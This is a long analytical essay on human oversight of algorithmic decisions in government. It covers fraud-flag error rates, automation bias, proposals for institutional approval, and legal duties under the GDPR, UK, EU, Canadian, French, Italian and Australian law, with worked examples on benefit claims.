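An official can meet both conditions and still make bad decisions. A commander who knowingly orders an unlawful attack has the weapon under control. Likewise, a minister who fully understood income averaging and accepted responsibility for it could have had Robodebt under control in this sense, but the debts would still have been false.

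### A fraud flag in numbers

Suppose a benefits agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 500 are fraudulent. Its tool flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 10% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Honest | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

Only about 30% of the flags are right (400 ÷ 1,350), because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 19 to one, and wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many false flags. Someone who has heard that the tool catches 80% of fraud may well expect 80% of the flags to be right. The supplier could also truthfully advertise that the tool classifies 89.5% of claims correctly, even though a tool that never flagged anyone would classify 95% correctly.

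Suppose the agency sanctions every flagged claimant unless an official overrides the flag, and officials override 10% of flags, which is 135. Even if every override clears an honest person, the agency still sanctions 950 − 135 = 815 honest people. If officials override flags at random, it sanctions about 855.

Officials who never made a mistake would override 950 flags, or 70%. Careful officials who cleared nine in ten of the honest claimants and, by mistake, one in ten of the fraudulent ones would override 855 + 40 = 895 flags, or 66%, and would still sanction 95 honest people. A manager who saw staff rejecting two thirds of the tool's flags would probably suspect that the staff were making mistakes.

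Officials who review only flagged claims never see the 100 frauds that the tool missed, however careful they are. The agency can estimate the number of missed frauds only by investigating unflagged claims at random. About one in 87 of these claims is fraudulent, so a sample of 865 would uncover ten frauds on average. These investigations are expensive, but without them nobody can know that the tool catches 80% of fraud.

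Officials cannot work any of this out from the flags on the screen, so the agency has to tell them that about 30 flags in 100 are right, and how it found out. The figure must be local and recent, because it depends on how much fraud there is as well as on the tool. If the share of fraudulent claims fell from 5% to 2% and the tool stayed the same, only about 14 flags in 100 would be right (160 ÷ 1,140). Officials also need to know which facts raised the score, so they can check them, and whether the tool is wrong more often about some groups than others.

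Officials also need enough time to check each flag. There is no general figure for how long a fraud check takes, so an agency should time experienced staff on a sample of real files. A check usually takes longer than the few minutes the Los Angeles students spent on a file, because the official may have to ring the claimant or wait for an employer's records. Suppose it takes 45 minutes of work. The 1,350 flags would then need about 1,010 hours, or 34 weeks for one official who spends 30 hours a week on files. If the agency gives that official only three weeks, each flag gets four minutes. That may be enough to read the flag and glance at the form, but hardly enough to discover that an employer entered the wrong dates.

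An agency that lacks the staff time to review every flagged claim properly would do better to use flags only to decide which claims to check first than to hurry the reviews. A flagged claim is about six times as likely to be fraudulent as the average claim, but that is a poor reason to stop someone's payments. If officials have time for only 120 proper checks, the agency can have them make those and let the other flags lapse.

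### Making real checks likely

Officials who have enough time to check an AI's output may still not do so. Researchers have proposed many ways of designing the work so that they do, but the evidence for most of these designs is limited. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) points out that studies in this field are typically short laboratory experiments on working with AI in general. Few of them involve public officials.

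One proposal is that officials record their own view before they see the system's output, because people who have seen a high risk score tend to notice the facts that fit it. Barot discusses a study in which both good and bad advice swayed doctors, whether the researchers labelled it as human or as AI. She suggests the doctors may have followed it simply because they had no chance to decide first, though the study did not test this. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites some direct support from experiments in which asking people for a preliminary decision improved the results of working with an algorithm. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, a guide for the British public sector, warn that the more a design forces officials to pay attention, the less they may like it.

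Fraud review is harder still because officials know that every claim in the queue has been flagged. The agency could mix in some unflagged claims without marking them, so that officials have to form their own view. These claims would also provide part of the agency's random sample. A second reviewer helps most when deciding the case without knowing what the first reviewer decided. EDPS distinguishes this from checking a colleague's decision, and notes that deciding independently avoids the influence of the first judgement.

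Links to the evidence make checking easier. The Los Angeles assistant had them, but the experiment did not test them separately from its other features. An explanation that gives the official nothing to check can do harm. In a study of 220 clinicians that EDPS describes, wrong recommendations led to worse choices of treatment when they came with simple, limited explanations. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites research suggesting that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, chiefly when using them is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to scrutinise the output. Following a link to the payslip behind a disputed figure is easier than working out the figure unaided, but using a chart of weighted factors probably is not.

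An authority can also reserve people's time for uncertain cases. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 95%. If the set has one answer, the decision goes through automatically, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. On certain tasks, people chose more accurately with such a set than without one. But the guarantee is an average over cases like those the developers used to set the system up. Up to 500 sets in 10,000 could leave out the right answer, and nobody would look at those with only one answer. The EDPS also warns against assuming that a system will hand over control whenever it meets something unusual. The system may not detect that the case is unusual, or its designers may have given it no way to hand over.

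Airports test baggage screeners with software called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and tells screeners at once whether they caught them. EDPS recommends similar tests for overseeing automated decisions but gives no trial results. There is related evidence that people who see a system fail during training are less prone to automation bias afterwards. The strongest argument for planting errors is that the authority knows the right answers and can therefore measure how many errors its officials catch. If a benefits agency planted 50 wrong flags and its officials caught five, it would learn within weeks that the review was not working. Spatola's research suggests repeating such tests, because people who got used to receiving direct answers later missed even obvious errors. However, a convincing false claim file is much harder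 to make than a picture of a gun in a suitcase, and the agency must make sure that the test harms no real claimant.

Feedback on outcomes may help officials learn when to trust a tool, but the feedback they usually get can mislead them. For example, if the agency sanctions 1,215 people, of whom 815 are honest, and a fifth of the honest ones appeal and win, officials will hear of 163 mistakes. That suggests an error rate of 13%, when the true rate is 67%. To give officials accurate feedback, the agency would have to reinvestigate a random sample of sanctions, including those that nobody contested.

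Override rates are the easiest thing to monitor, but they are easily misread. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS thinks this casts doubt on how independently the officers judged, though the recommendations may simply have been good. The rate becomes informative when the authority compares it with the system's known error rate. In the fraud example, officials override 10% of flags although 70% are wrong, so they must be accepting most of the wrong ones. A fixed target for overrides would not help, since officials could meet it by overriding at random. Green suggests also tracking overrides by race, because officials may use discretion more generously for some people than for others.

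None of these measures will work if officials get into trouble for disagreeing with the system. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Sterz and colleagues point out that even having to write a report after each override may put officials off, but Zerilli and colleagues found signs that people use algorithms more carefully when they have to answer for their decisions. Both can be right, and if officials have to give reasons for accepting a flag as well as for rejecting one, accountability no longer pushes them to accept it. The evidence for protecting staff who disagree comes from cases like Poland's rather than from trials,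 but the measure costs little and the others depend on it.

### Green's objection

All of these designs assume that people can oversee a system if the authority gives them the right conditions, which Green doubts. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, official guidance and manuals for risk-assessment tools, that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

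Green argues that all three kinds of policy require something people cannot reliably do. An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by adding someone to rubber-stamp them. Discretion lets people override the algorithm, but in most of the research he reviews they did so badly. Policies on meaningful oversight require officials to be free to disagree with the system, to understand it and to weigh all the evidence. But freedom to disagree leads to the same bad overrides, explanations can increase trust in wrong advice, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Green traces the problem to an irony that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Organisations automate a job because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to make sure the machine is doing it properly.

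Green also argues that policies requiring human oversight make bad systems seem acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court had serious worries about COMPAS, a commercial risk score, but allowed judges to consider it in sentencing as long as they used their discretion. It upheld the sentence in that case because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is pointless if it is not allowed to change any sentence, and that a court that distrusts a score should not let judges see it.

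Oversight policies also shift blame to lower-ranking staff. After Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man because of a false face-recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators. The investigators may have been sloppy, but they had not chosen to buy a system that the chief had admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

Green accepts that good design may improve oversight, and he cites the Allegheny study as an exception. The Los Angeles experiment, which came after his survey, is another. But better evidence about officials would not fully answer Green, because part of his argument would hold even if they caught every error. Critics of face recognition and predictive policing object to the surveillance itself, and flawless oversight would only make such a programme harder to oppose.

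### Replacing the official, or equipping them?

Green proposes institutional oversight in two stages, both before an agency starts to use a system. He does not want governments simply to remove human oversight or to give up algorithms.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report to justify its plan. It must show that using the algorithm would not cross a red line, such as violating fundamental rights. The agency then considers how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is, judged by rigorous, open tests. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the agency can rely mainly on the algorithm. In cases between these two, people should decide by default, and the agency may add the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their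 decisions.

The agency must also produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. Green proposes testing how well people work with the algorithm, first with lay people, because such experiments are quick and cheap, and then with practitioners in a laboratory. The agency would continue monitoring after the launch. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) similarly discusses controlled experiments that compare how well different designs support oversight.

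In the second stage the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. Green bases this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies he suggests something like the existing procedure for new regulations, in which the agency has to publish its proposal and respond to comments.

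The idea has gained support since 2022. The EDPS also says that human oversight cannot repair a fundamentally flawed system, and calls for public evaluation and approval before use. *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo for US states, complains that too many leaders plan how to use AI before asking whether to use it at all.

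Green's procedure would leave decisions on sanctions to people in the case of the invented fraud tool, and they should not treat its flags as evidence of guilt. Deciding whether someone has deceived the agency requires judgement, and a tool whose flags are wrong 70% of the time cannot be trusted with it. Choosing which claims to investigate first requires much less discretion, and the tool does this far better than chance, so it could do most of the sorting.

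Where a machine is clearly better than people at a task, Zerilli and colleagues would effectively bar people from interfering with its output. This is sensible for a narrow subtask such as adding up earnings, but risky if the task expands unnoticed from predicting fraud to punishing it, because the tool's track record covers only prediction.

Institutional oversight mostly makes individual control possible rather than replacing it. Officials cannot measure a tool's error rate by themselves, give themselves 45 minutes for each file, or stop their managers from punishing them for overriding it. The institution has to do these things, and Green's first stage would require it to prove that it had. An agency that cannot prove this should stop presenting its officials as a safeguard, and either drop the system or defend it openly as automation.

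But approving a system in advance cannot settle an individual case. A council can decide that a fraud tool is good enough for sorting claims, but it will never see the letter from the employer who got the dates wrong. Someone with the power to act on that letter has to read it. Institutions can also fail as officials do. The Australian Cabinet approved Robodebt after officials had hidden the legal advice against it. A published report might have exposed the averaging method to lawyers and claimants before the first debt notice went out, provided its writers had described the method honestly.

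## What does the law require of officials who rely on AI?

Green wants agencies to prove that their oversight works before they use a system, but few legal systems require anything like that. Most existing duties depend on how much of the decision the machine makes. Some apply only when the machine decides alone, so an authority may be able to avoid them by having an official sign the decision. Others apply whenever an official relies on the machine's output, and these matter most to someone whose refusal an official has signed.

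### When the machine decides alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An authority can still automate such a decision if a law authorises this and provides suitable safeguards. Breaches can lead to large fines. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links Article 22 to an €825 million fine for Uber.

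Much depends on the word "solely". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted it in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor credit score. SCHUFA would not explain the score in detail, arguing partly that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the applicant could have demanded an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

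Two weeks later Austria's highest administrative court applied this reasoning to a public authority. The national employment service planned to have a program estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work and sort them into three groups, with advisers keeping the final say. The court sent the case back to a lower court to examine how far the estimate would determine what the advisers did. This approach gives more weight to what officials do in practice than to what the rules allow. Under it, the Polish job advisers whose managers forbade overrides would probably have been making automated decisions, even though the rules let them depart from the algorithm.

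In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on how automated decisions must be explained. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Under the GDPR, people subject to such decisions can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court held that the credit agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Giving the customer a complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which says how far different data would have changed the result, might be enough. An agency that wants to protect a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

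This right covers automated decisions as defined in Article 22. If an official considers a score but does not draw strongly on it, the person affected cannot use the ruling to demand an explanation of the score.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has now replaced it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose rules on automated decisions took full effect on 5 February 2026, generally allows an authority to let a machine make significant decisions about people. Article 22C requires the authority to tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22B is stricter about sensitive data, including health data. A machine may decide alone on such data only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either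 necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

All of this applies only if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The Act does not define the phrase, except to say that anyone applying it must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the data protection regulator, filled in some of the detail in a draft of March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* The official should:

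- review the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

These criteria apply to every case, so checking a sample is not enough. Having people design the system or type in the data is not enough either. The authority should also keep a record of what the official did. Australia's planned disability budgets would not meet the criteria, because the delegate who signs them cannot change the amount.

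The draft is less clear about time, so an official with four minutes for each fraud flag might satisfy the criteria on paper. In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026) quotes Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach a view that the system has not simply shaped. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need real permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

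A less obvious weakness is the draft's definition of a decision. The ICO does not count a system as deciding when it only applies a simple rule that a human has already set, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. An agency running a British version of Robodebt could therefore argue that its software decided nothing, because averaging a year's income over 26 fortnights is also a simple rule set by humans. A claimant could reply that the calculation evaluated their personal circumstances. If the agency's argument succeeded, the safeguards could perversely cover a sophisticated model but not the averaging rule that did so much harm in Australia.

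The Act sets different tests for other bodies. The police can withhold the safeguards for certain reasons, such as protecting an investigation, if someone is meaningfully involved in reconsidering the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as automated only if no human had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would therefore not count as automated if an officer had an override button but never used it.

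The British test may still change, because ministers can define meaningful involvement for particular kinds of case by regulations that both Houses of Parliament must approve. In its *ADM impact assessment* (2026), the ICO found evidence that organisations apply the idea inconsistently. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September 2026. Its November report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

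### Duties that remain when an official decides

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by risk, and its Annex III lists the high-risk uses. These include assessing eligibility for public benefits, assisting with asylum applications and helping judges apply the law, whether or not a human has the final say.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers, here the authorities that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor how the system performs, and to tell people when it makes or assists decisions about them. These duties are close to the conditions for informed control,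 but neither article requires proof that overseers actually catch errors, and Green doubts that they can.

Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, someone seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. *EU AI Act Article 86*, agentliability-eu's guide for deployers, notes that the authority must give this explanation, using information the developer supplies. The authority therefore cannot send the person to the developer instead.

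Most of these duties are not yet in force. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the technical standards for complying with them were late. The standards bodies had published only one by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated since its publication. Under the amended *Article 113*, Articles 14 and 26 will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. The 2024 version of the Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems they already used comply.

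The right to an explanation in Article 86 should have applied since 2 August 2026, because it is not in the list of exceptions that Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. An authority could argue that no system is legally high-risk before then, so nobody can claim an explanation yet. A claimant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists. The wording supports either view, and a court will probably have to decide.

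Since 2019, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has covered technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement. Before using such a system, a federal department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that rates the system's likely effect on people at one of four levels. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision. These requirements resemble the first stage of Green's procedure, except that the department need not show that human review improves decisions. The directive is an instruction from the government to its own departments rather than a statute, so breaching it does not automatically make a decision unlawful.

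Canada also published a register of federal AI systems in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries and found that the register described the tools' technical capabilities but obscured the discretion and training needed to use them. A citizen can learn from the register that a department has a system, but not how much its officials rely on it.

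Canadian courts have so far paid more attention to the decision than to the tool. In *Haghshenas* (2023), a man refused a Canadian work permit objected that the officer had used software called Chinook to process the application. The Federal Court replied that the officer had made the decision, whatever the software had contributed, and that the court's job was to ask whether the decision was reasonable on the record. This approach protects applicants when an officer's reasons are poor, but it protects them less when the officer gives sensible reasons based on an incomplete summary.

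### French and Italian courts on algorithms

In 2018 the French Constitutional Council upheld, with conditions, a law that allowed public authorities to base individual decisions solely on an algorithm. The authority must master the algorithm and any changes to it, so that it can explain to the person concerned, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied the algorithm to them. It may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval, or on one whose workings it cannot disclose without revealing a legally protected secret.

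These conditions are hard to meet with a neural network. An authority can stop the network from revising itself by freezing it and approving each new version. But the authority still has to explain in detail how the network processed this claimant's case, and a table estimating how much each input contributed may not be enough.

The Council was concerned with decisions based solely on an algorithm, but the French administrative code also covers individual decisions to which an algorithm only contributes. The authority must generally state in the decision that an algorithm was used. If the person affected asks, the authority must explain how much the algorithm contributed and in what way, which data it used, and how it weighted them. The duty to disclose therefore applies even when an official signs the decision, although there are exceptions for legally protected secrets.

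The Italian rulings came from a dispute over how an algorithm assigned teachers to posts after a national hiring programme in 2015. It gave some teachers jobs that were far from home and did not match their preferences. In April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, treated the algorithm as an administrative rule written in mathematical form. The authority therefore had to be able to translate the algorithm into the legal rule behind it, and judges had to be able to review it fully.

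In December 2019 the same court set out three principles. People must be able to know that an algorithm is in use and understand its logic. An algorithm must not be the only basis for a decision that seriously affects someone, so a human must be able to check, confirm or reject its result. And the authority must prevent discrimination, including by correcting faulty data. The court also held that protecting suppliers does not justify secrecy, reasoning that a company that supplies software for the exercise of public power accepts the transparency this requires. These requirements are far stricter than the practice in American courts that use COMPAS without seeing its formula.

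### The duty to inquire

English law has no comparable ruling on algorithms, but it has a general duty that applies to any public decision, with or without a computer. The duty comes from a dispute about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensive schools, which admit pupils of all abilities. After a local election in 1976, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools. It had only a few months to select pupils for them, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary considered the decision unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out the original plan.

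The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against the minister. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, not whether its selection procedure was a good one. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers' help.

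Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that this duty extends to AI, so an official who relies on a recommendation should make reasonable inquiries into both the individual case and whether the system is suitable and reliable. How much they must find out depends on the statute and on how heavily they rely on the system. Because the duty concerns the official's basis for deciding, it applies to the decisions that Article 22C leaves out.

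The duty is not very strict, however. In 2014, in a case about where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court held that it is mainly up to the authority to decide which inquiries to make. Judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied that it knew enough, a test called the *Wednesbury* standard after a 1947 case about a cinema licence. They do not intervene merely because further inquiry would have been sensible.

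Huq reports that Paul Craig, a scholar of administrative law, doubts that this standard is adequate for AI. Craig thinks the duty should be more demanding where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer review where it threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing standard can become more demanding by itself, because when an authority relies heavily on a system, evidence of the system's reliability may be so central that deciding without it is irrational.

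If the agency in the previous section stopped payments because of fraud flags whose accuracy nobody had measured, it would probably lose on either view. The two views could lead to different results if the agency had relied on the supplier's test from a region with more fraud, where 30 flags in 100 were right, compared with 14 in 100 in its own region. Under Huq's approach, a judge would ask whether any reasonable agency could have been satisfied with that test, and might say yes. Under Craig's, the judge could decide that the risk to people's income required a local test. Huq's approach is easier for courts to adopt because it needs no new doctrine, but it defers more to authorities that may not understand the tools they have bought.

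Some support already exists for requiring more of officials in sensitive cases. In *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy*, Kumar-Banerjee (2026) reads a recent case as suggesting that the Home Secretary has a heavier duty of inquiry than people had thought when she makes certain decisions to detain migrants. Practising lawyers are also applying the duty to AI. *AI in local decision making*, a guide for councils by the law firm Browne Jacobson, warns that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it cannot explain the origin, relevance or quality of important inputs.

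Equality law has gone further than *Tameside* in one respect. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal examined South Wales Police's use of live face recognition software, whose supplier would not disclose its training data. The court found that the force had broken its duty to consider equality, even though there was no clear evidence that the software was biased. The force had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through an independent check, that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sexual bias. The force argued that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it, but the court did not accept this as a substitute for examining the software.

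### Australia after Robodebt

Australian statutes let computers make many decisions and treat the results as those of the responsible official. Yet *Addressing disconnection* notes judges' emphasis on human thought as part of a valid decision. In *Pintarich* (2018), a tax official used software to generate a letter that appeared to waive part of the interest on a man's tax debt. He paid the sum in the letter, but the tax office later demanded the interest. Most of the judges held that the office had not decided to waive it, because no official had gone through the process of reaching that conclusion. The man was left to bear the consequences of the tax office's error, so requiring human thought can help the authority as well as the citizen.

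The royal commission into Robodebt recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. The framework would include a clear path for people to seek review, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Automated decision-making*. The commission also wanted departments to publish plain-language explanations on their websites and independent experts to have access to the rules and algorithms. The government accepted the recommendation and consulted on a framework in late 2024. A year later, AUSPUBLAW's *Regulating Automated Government Decision-Making* (2025), an academic's book review, still described regulation as a matter of debate and discussed fears of a "Robodebt 2.0". The legal scholar Yee-Fui Ng, who wrote the book, wants stronger management controls inside agencies as well as supervision by courts and parliament.

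A more modest reform is due to take effect on 10 December 2026. Under a 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act, organisations, including federal agencies, will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs. The duty also covers programs that do something substantially and directly related to the decision, so it can extend to decision support. But a privacy policy describes decisions in general, so a claimant won't learn from it what the software did in their case.

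### A refusal signed after reading a summary

Suppose an official in England refuses a disability benefit after reading the AI summary from the earlier example. The summary cites page 412 of the medical file as evidence that the claimant can stand for six hours a day, but omits the contrary report on page 790. The official checks page 412, finds the citation correct and signs the refusal. The refusal letter does not mention AI.

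British officials already use such tools. The Home Office has tried one that summarises asylum interviews, and its 2025 evaluation reported that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) criticises the lack of adequate assessment of how the tools affect the quality of decisions or how far they discriminate.

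The main protections for the benefit claimant are these:

| Protection | Does it apply? | Who must show what |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22C safeguards | Only if the official's involvement was not meaningful | The authority must be able to show that it was |
| Access to personal data | Yes | The authority must supply the summary if she asks, unless an exemption applies |
| Benefit appeal | Yes | She must persuade the tribunal that she qualifies |
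| *Tameside* duty | Yes | She must show that no reasonable authority would have thought its inquiries sufficient |
| Equality duty | Yes | The authority needs evidence that it considered possible discrimination |

The official opened the file and could have granted the claim, so her involvement was probably meaningful and the four safeguards in Article 22C would not be required. If she had signed without looking at anything, the authority would be in a much worse position than having to provide those safeguards, because the decision used health data and Article 22B forbids a machine to make such a decision alone unless one of the conditions is met. The authority therefore has a strong reason to record which pages she opened and why she refused the claim.

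The claimant's best remedy is the ordinary appeal. The tribunal decides the case afresh, so she can win by pointing to page 790 without proving anything about AI. But she must know the page exists and realise that the official did not take it into account. A request for her personal data could reveal the summary and the omission, because an account of her health is her personal data regardless of who made the decision. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide for London's councils, likewise notes that transparency duties often apply outside Article 22.

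If she went to court instead, she could argue that the official had failed to inquire into both the file and the tool. A helpful precedent, *Peko-Wallsend* (1986), concerns an Australian minister who decided on an Aboriginal land claim after reading a brief that left out a mining company's information about where a uranium deposit lay. The High Court of Australia set the decision aside. It held that the minister could rely on a summary, but if the summary omitted a material fact that he was bound to consider, he had not considered that fact. English judges need not follow this ruling, but it would be strange if they were more forgiving because a machine had written the summary. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, makes a similar point about public consultations, saying that an authority may rely on an AI summary of the responses only if the summary is fair and gives the most important points enough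 prominence.

An argument about the tool would be harder to win. She would need to know how often its summaries omit contrary evidence, and the authority may never have measured this. If it hasn't, that failure is her best evidence under Huq's argument. But courts normally expect people to use an available appeal first. If her appeal succeeds, she gets the benefit without anyone examining the tool, and the next claimant's summary may be just as incomplete.

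The main gap in English law concerns cases where an official is involved enough to keep the decision outside Article 22C but still misses what the system missed. The authority then has no general duty to tell the claimant in the refusal letter that it used AI, so she may never think to ask for the summary. In France, the letter would normally have to mention the algorithm if the authority had based its decision partly on it. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the British legal landscape "patchy and confused". Local Government Lawyer reports that the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms to Parliament, has taken on a project on automated decisions in the public sector.

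The AI Act may not close the same gap in the EU. It classes systems that assess eligibility for benefits as high-risk, but exempts those that only carry out a preparatory task, such as searching or indexing files. A supplier could argue that its tool only prepares the file for the official. But the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and profiling includes using personal data to evaluate someone's health. A tool that copies out passages might therefore be exempt, while one that concludes "the claimant can stand for six hours a day" might not. A supplier that claims the exemption must document its reasons, so an authority should ask to see them before buying the tool.

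### Political promises of human control

On 30 November 2026 the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, his office set out his plan to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

Burnham's speech gives claimants no rights they can enforce, and it mainly warned of a different danger, that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Governments could prevent that and still let benefits officials sign refusals based on incomplete summaries. To help those claimants, a law would have to specify who checks the output, what they must be able to change, what the authority must record and what it must tell the person affected. According to Business Quarter, Burnham indicated that international principles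 should come before a British AI bill, so Parliament may not pass such a law soon.

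## Can a culture of discernment counter opacity?

Without waiting for Parliament, an authority can give officials time to question an AI summary, or ask them to record why they disagreed with one. Habits like these might partly make up for what officials cannot find out about a system. They depend on discernment, which here means judging when to rely on an output, which questions it cannot answer and when to decide against it.

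In the disability claim with the incomplete AI summary, a discerning official checks the quotation from page 412 before relying on it, searches the file for what the summary may have left out, and rejects the summary's conclusion when she finds page 790. She can do this without knowing how the model works. An authority has a discernment culture if its training, habits and working conditions make this behaviour normal. Otherwise, claimants depend on getting an unusually conscientious official.

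### From the single output to the whole system

Barot describes "hybrid" decisions, to which the machine contributes computing power and people contribute discernment. Officials can exercise that discernment only if they can evaluate the output, a condition the French data protection authority had already raised in a 2017 report on how people can keep control of algorithms. Barot divides responsibility for such decisions between the public authority, which knows the risks of its own work, and the developer, who must make the system work properly and give people the means to learn how to use it.

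In *Magnifica Humanitas*, his 2026 letter on AI, Pope Leo XIV asks for discernment about AI systems themselves as well as their outputs. He writes that developers "cultivate" these systems rather than build them, so even developers have only a limited understanding of how they work. Yet every system reflects choices about what to measure, what to ignore and how to classify people. If an authority lets a system decide who deserves help, and nobody takes responsibility for that judgement, those choices govern people without any politician having to defend them. The outcome also looks neutral, which makes it hard to object to. Leo concludes that somebody must be answerable at every stage, from the design to the individual decision. This requires law, independent oversight, informed users and politicians who do not abdicate their responsibility. He also wants communities to take part in the discernment,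 not just to supervise standards that others have already set.

A secular reader can accept most of this. Leo grounds human dignity in God, but the argument works just as well for someone who believes only that citizens have equal standing before the law. It also does not depend on his more disputed claim that AI systems do not understand what they produce, since a system that did understand would still not be accountable to voters. His contrast between algorithms and human compassion and mercy is less convincing, because Dutch officials and judges showed wronged parents little of either for years. His claim about neutrality is only sometimes true. British pupils objected loudly to the A-level algorithm, but they could see what it had done to their grades. Leo also defends adopting AI more slowly as a form of care, but someone who has waited 231 days for a disability decision may reasonably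 disagree.

### Can officials keep the skill?

An official who can no longer judge a case unaided has nothing to compare an AI's output with. The immediate threat is what Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call "cognitive surrender", or adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading, in which someone delegates a defined task but keeps control of the reasoning. For example, an official who has software add up a claimant's earnings is offloading, while one who asks it whether the claimant can work and copies out the answer has surrendered the judgement.

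Shaw and Nave tested this on 1,372 people with puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to be right on some questions and wrong on others. They consulted it on more than half the questions. In the first experiment, the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 points when it was wrong, compared with having no chatbot. Using it also made people more confident, even after errors. According to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*, participants accepted wrong answers 80% of the time. Accuracy fell by much less, presumably because people did not always consult the chatbot and would have got some puzzles wrong anyway.

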